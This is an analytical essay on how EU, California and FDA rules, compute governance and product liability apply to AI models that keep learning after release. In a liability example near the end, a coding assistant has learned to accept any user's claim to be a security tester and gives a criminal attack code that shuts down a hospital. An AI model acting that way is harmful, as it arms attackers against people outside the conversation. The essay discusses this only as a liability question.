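The example model adds a third of its original compute, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 67 days. Under the EU guidelines, this has no legal effect if the original developer does the training. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. After ten years of daily learning, the developer would have used 18 times the original compute, and the Commission would still treat the result as the same model.

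The one-third criterion applies to companies that modify someone else's model. If the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, the Commission will normally treat the company as the provider of a new model. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the example's learning pass would reach in 56 days. The criterion could affect companies such as Cursor, which built Composer on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

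The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's risks. This partly applies to the original provider's own updates too, since a developer may not be able to foresee where its model's learning will lead. However, calling the model new would add less than it seems, because the original provider already has to assess systemic risks continuously. The guidelines expect more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before key decisions. Releasing a new version of a frozen model is an obvious key decision, but a model that changes every night has no equivalent. The timing of its thorough reviews therefore depends largely on the length of the intervals, which the guidelines don't specify.

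They also don't specify how to add up a long series of small updates by another company. If every night's training counted as a separate modification, none would ever reach a third of the original compute. Similarly, if a company split the example's learning equally among a million customers' private copies, each copy would take about 180,000 years to add that much. Counting the copies together might make sense, but they would be different models, and one could become dangerous while the others didn't.

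### High-risk systems and changes planned in advance

The AI Act has separate rules for systems with high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices, and these rules don't depend on training compute. Before selling such a system, the provider has to show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The amended text, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

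Article 43(4) of the Act applies this idea to systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance aren't a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15(4) requires providers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns from later.

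Suppose a recruitment tool ranks applicants and retrains every month on records of which new employees stayed for a year. The provider could describe the retraining in advance and set a minimum accuracy and a maximum difference between the scores of equally qualified men and women. Monthly changes within those limits would arguably need no new assessment. A feedback loop is also likely, because the training data would cover only people the employer hired, many of them on the tool's recommendation, and would include no evidence of mistaken rejections.

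A provider can describe how a system will learn much more easily than what it will learn. A plan could cover almost any change if it only had to describe the learning procedure, but hardly any system that learns broadly could qualify if the plan had to list every change in behaviour. Article 43(4) refers to changes in performance as well as changes to the system, which suggests that the provider must commit to some limits on the results.

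Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and the Commission's guidelines give these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine those providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
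| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

One reason for the delay was a lack of agreed technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the first standard for high-risk systems came out only that month, and the others were still in development.

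The later dates could create a loophole for systems that learn. Legal 500 explains that the Act covers a high-risk system placed on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool sold in November 2027 might behave very differently by 2030, but its provider could argue that the design had not changed, because learning was always part of it.

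### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later training does count. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, the total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The example model would therefore come under the law eventually, even if its developer never started another large training run:

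| Daily work | FLOP added per day | Adds a third of original compute | Passes 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning pass | 6 × 10²² | 67 days | 4 years |
| Learning pass and practice | 8.6 × 10²³ | 5 days | 102 days |

If generating the practice text didn't count in California, the last figure would be 133 days. Either way, practice largely determines when the law starts to apply to the model.

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, which include contributing to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people or to at least $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law relies mainly on transparency, requiring a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. It doesn't attach a number to "substantially modified", so it is clear when a learning model first becomes a frontier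 model but not when it later needs another report.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, did set a numerical threshold. According to a California Assembly analysis, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model. At the example's rates, learning alone would reach that threshold in 500 days, and learning with practice would reach it in 35. The threshold would have been easy to apply, but it had no particular connection to whether the model had become more dangerous.

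### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes before they happen. The maker of an AI medical device can include a predetermined change control plan in its first application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can update the device without a new application for each change the plan covers, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain. The FDA published final guidance in December 2024 and a further version in August 2025. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes what a plan should contain:

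1. The changes the maker intends to make.
2. How it will develop, test and introduce them.
3. An assessment of their effects.

In February 2020, for example, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff position an ultrasound probe to get usable images of the heart. The authorisation included a plan for future changes. Under such a plan, the maker can collect data, train a new version, test it by the agreed method and then release it, so the device doesn't have to learn from every patient. Cursor updates Composer in much the same way, but here a regulator has checked the limits on changes.

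Such a plan seems better than counting FLOP for detecting dangerous changes, because a small amount of training on bad data could make a heart scanner unsafe. It works largely because a scanner has one job, and experts can judge whether its images are good enough. Nobody could write an equally complete plan for a general-purpose assistant. A developer could still commit to some limits on drift, but the model might change in ways those limits didn't cover.

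### What outsiders can see

Regulators can enforce these rules only if they know which models are learning. Researchers who favour compute governance, the regulation of AI through the hardware it needs, think regulators can find this out for the most powerful systems. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, chips can be counted, governments can deny people access to them, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

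The argument applies fairly well to a large model that practises all day. In the example, that practice needs 23,000 accelerators, and a developer could hardly buy them, or the electricity to run them, without suppliers and power companies knowing.

Satellite images and electricity bills might show that a company has enough hardware for continual learning, but not whether it is doing any. From outside, the learning pass alone would look like slightly heavier use by customers, especially if the developer trained the model on the same GPUs that serve it, as Alchemist does.

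Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way for inspectors to check how a model was trained. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. The developer would later describe its training to inspectors, who would check whether that training could have produced the recorded weights. Shavit designed the scheme to catch large secret training runs, but a similar one could help detect continual learning, because a model's fingerprint changes when its weights do. The fingerprints would have to cover adapters as well. The scheme also requires cooperation from chipmakers and developers, and inspectors couldn't tell from the fingerprints whether a change was harmful.

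### Small models below every threshold

In an October 2026 article in Mint, the lawyer Rahul Matthan takes the opposing view, that hardware will be a poor guide to danger once models learn in use. Regulators use training compute and model size to estimate what a model can do, and he thinks this works only because the weights don't change after release. He argues that small models could soon become far more capable than their size suggests while staying well below any threshold for scrutiny.

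He is right that the thresholds would miss such models. If a law firm ran eight of the example's accelerators continuously to train its own model, they would use about 11 kW, roughly as much as four electric kettles. They would add about 10²³ FLOP a year, so adding 10²⁵ would take about a century. The EU's rules for counting compute also favour small models trained on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, because the compute that went into the stronger model doesn't count towards the small model's total.

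The evidence that small models could gain dangerous abilities this way is much weaker. Matthan's main example is SEAL's success on eight puzzles that the researchers selected. The result shows that a small model can get much better at a narrow task, but not that it can approach a frontier model in general. A narrow ability could still do harm, for example if the model became very good at finding one kind of software flaw.

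The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may require further laws. The European Commission can already designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. But the Commission would first have to know about the model, and it might never hear of one that had learned inside a single law firm.

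Both sides could be right about different systems. Tracking hardware can identify the few companies whose models learn from millions of people and practise on a huge scale, but not every small model that learns on a private computer. Sastry and colleagues themselves recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. Monitoring it would mean inspecting ordinary offices and phones, which would be very intrusive and probably wouldn't work.

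For the large companies, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests continuous certification, in which regulators watch a model's behaviour as it changes instead of approving it once. Auditors would need lasting access to the weights, the training data and the way the system updates. The Initiative also proposes in its post that test reports state how long they remain valid. A report on the example model might expire after 60 days, or sooner if the developer added more than a certain amount of practice. This approach would be more useful than waiting for the model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, but regulators would need many more technical staff, and more people could see customers' private work.

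### Liability for what a system learned after sale

Monitoring will miss some problems, and courts will then have to decide who pays for the harm. Suppose the coding assistant has learned to accept any user's claim to be a security tester, and a criminal uses this to get attack code and shut down a hospital. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that the harm could come from the original training, the later learning or both, whereas liability law tends to be based on a decision that someone made. Here the developer did decide to train the model on users' satisfaction, but it may be very hard to prove that this decision caused the attack.

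Matthan proposes treating AI like electricity. Power companies aren't responsible for faulty wiring inside a house, because their liability ends at the meter. He thinks developers should have to build safeguards that survive continual learning, but after that they shouldn't be liable for what a model learns from its users. He would make businesses that deploy learning models strictly liable, so they would pay for any resulting harm however careful they had been. He wants the liability to be serious enough that nobody would use such a model without caution.

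This is reasonable for a private model that a law firm trains on its own documents, because the firm chooses the material and benefits from the result. It is a poor fit for a shared model, because if one customer's corrections make the assistant unsafe for another, the second customer would be liable for training it didn't provide and couldn't inspect. Electricity also doesn't change when other customers use it differently. Strict liability works best when it falls on someone who can prevent the harm. With shared weights, that is usually the developer, which chooses the rewards, filters the data and can restore an old version.

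The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. If the technical evidence is too complex for an injured person to prove the case, a court can sometimes presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Good records of each update would help a developer rebut that presumption.

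If continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the directive's preamble treats the modified product as entering the market when the change happens, which can restart the usual ten-year limit on claims. An assistant could therefore count as the same model throughout under the AI Act guidelines but as a series of new products in a liability case.

The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. If the assistant relearned the wrong unit and a company sold its stock for a hundredth of the price, the company would have to rely on its contract with the developer.
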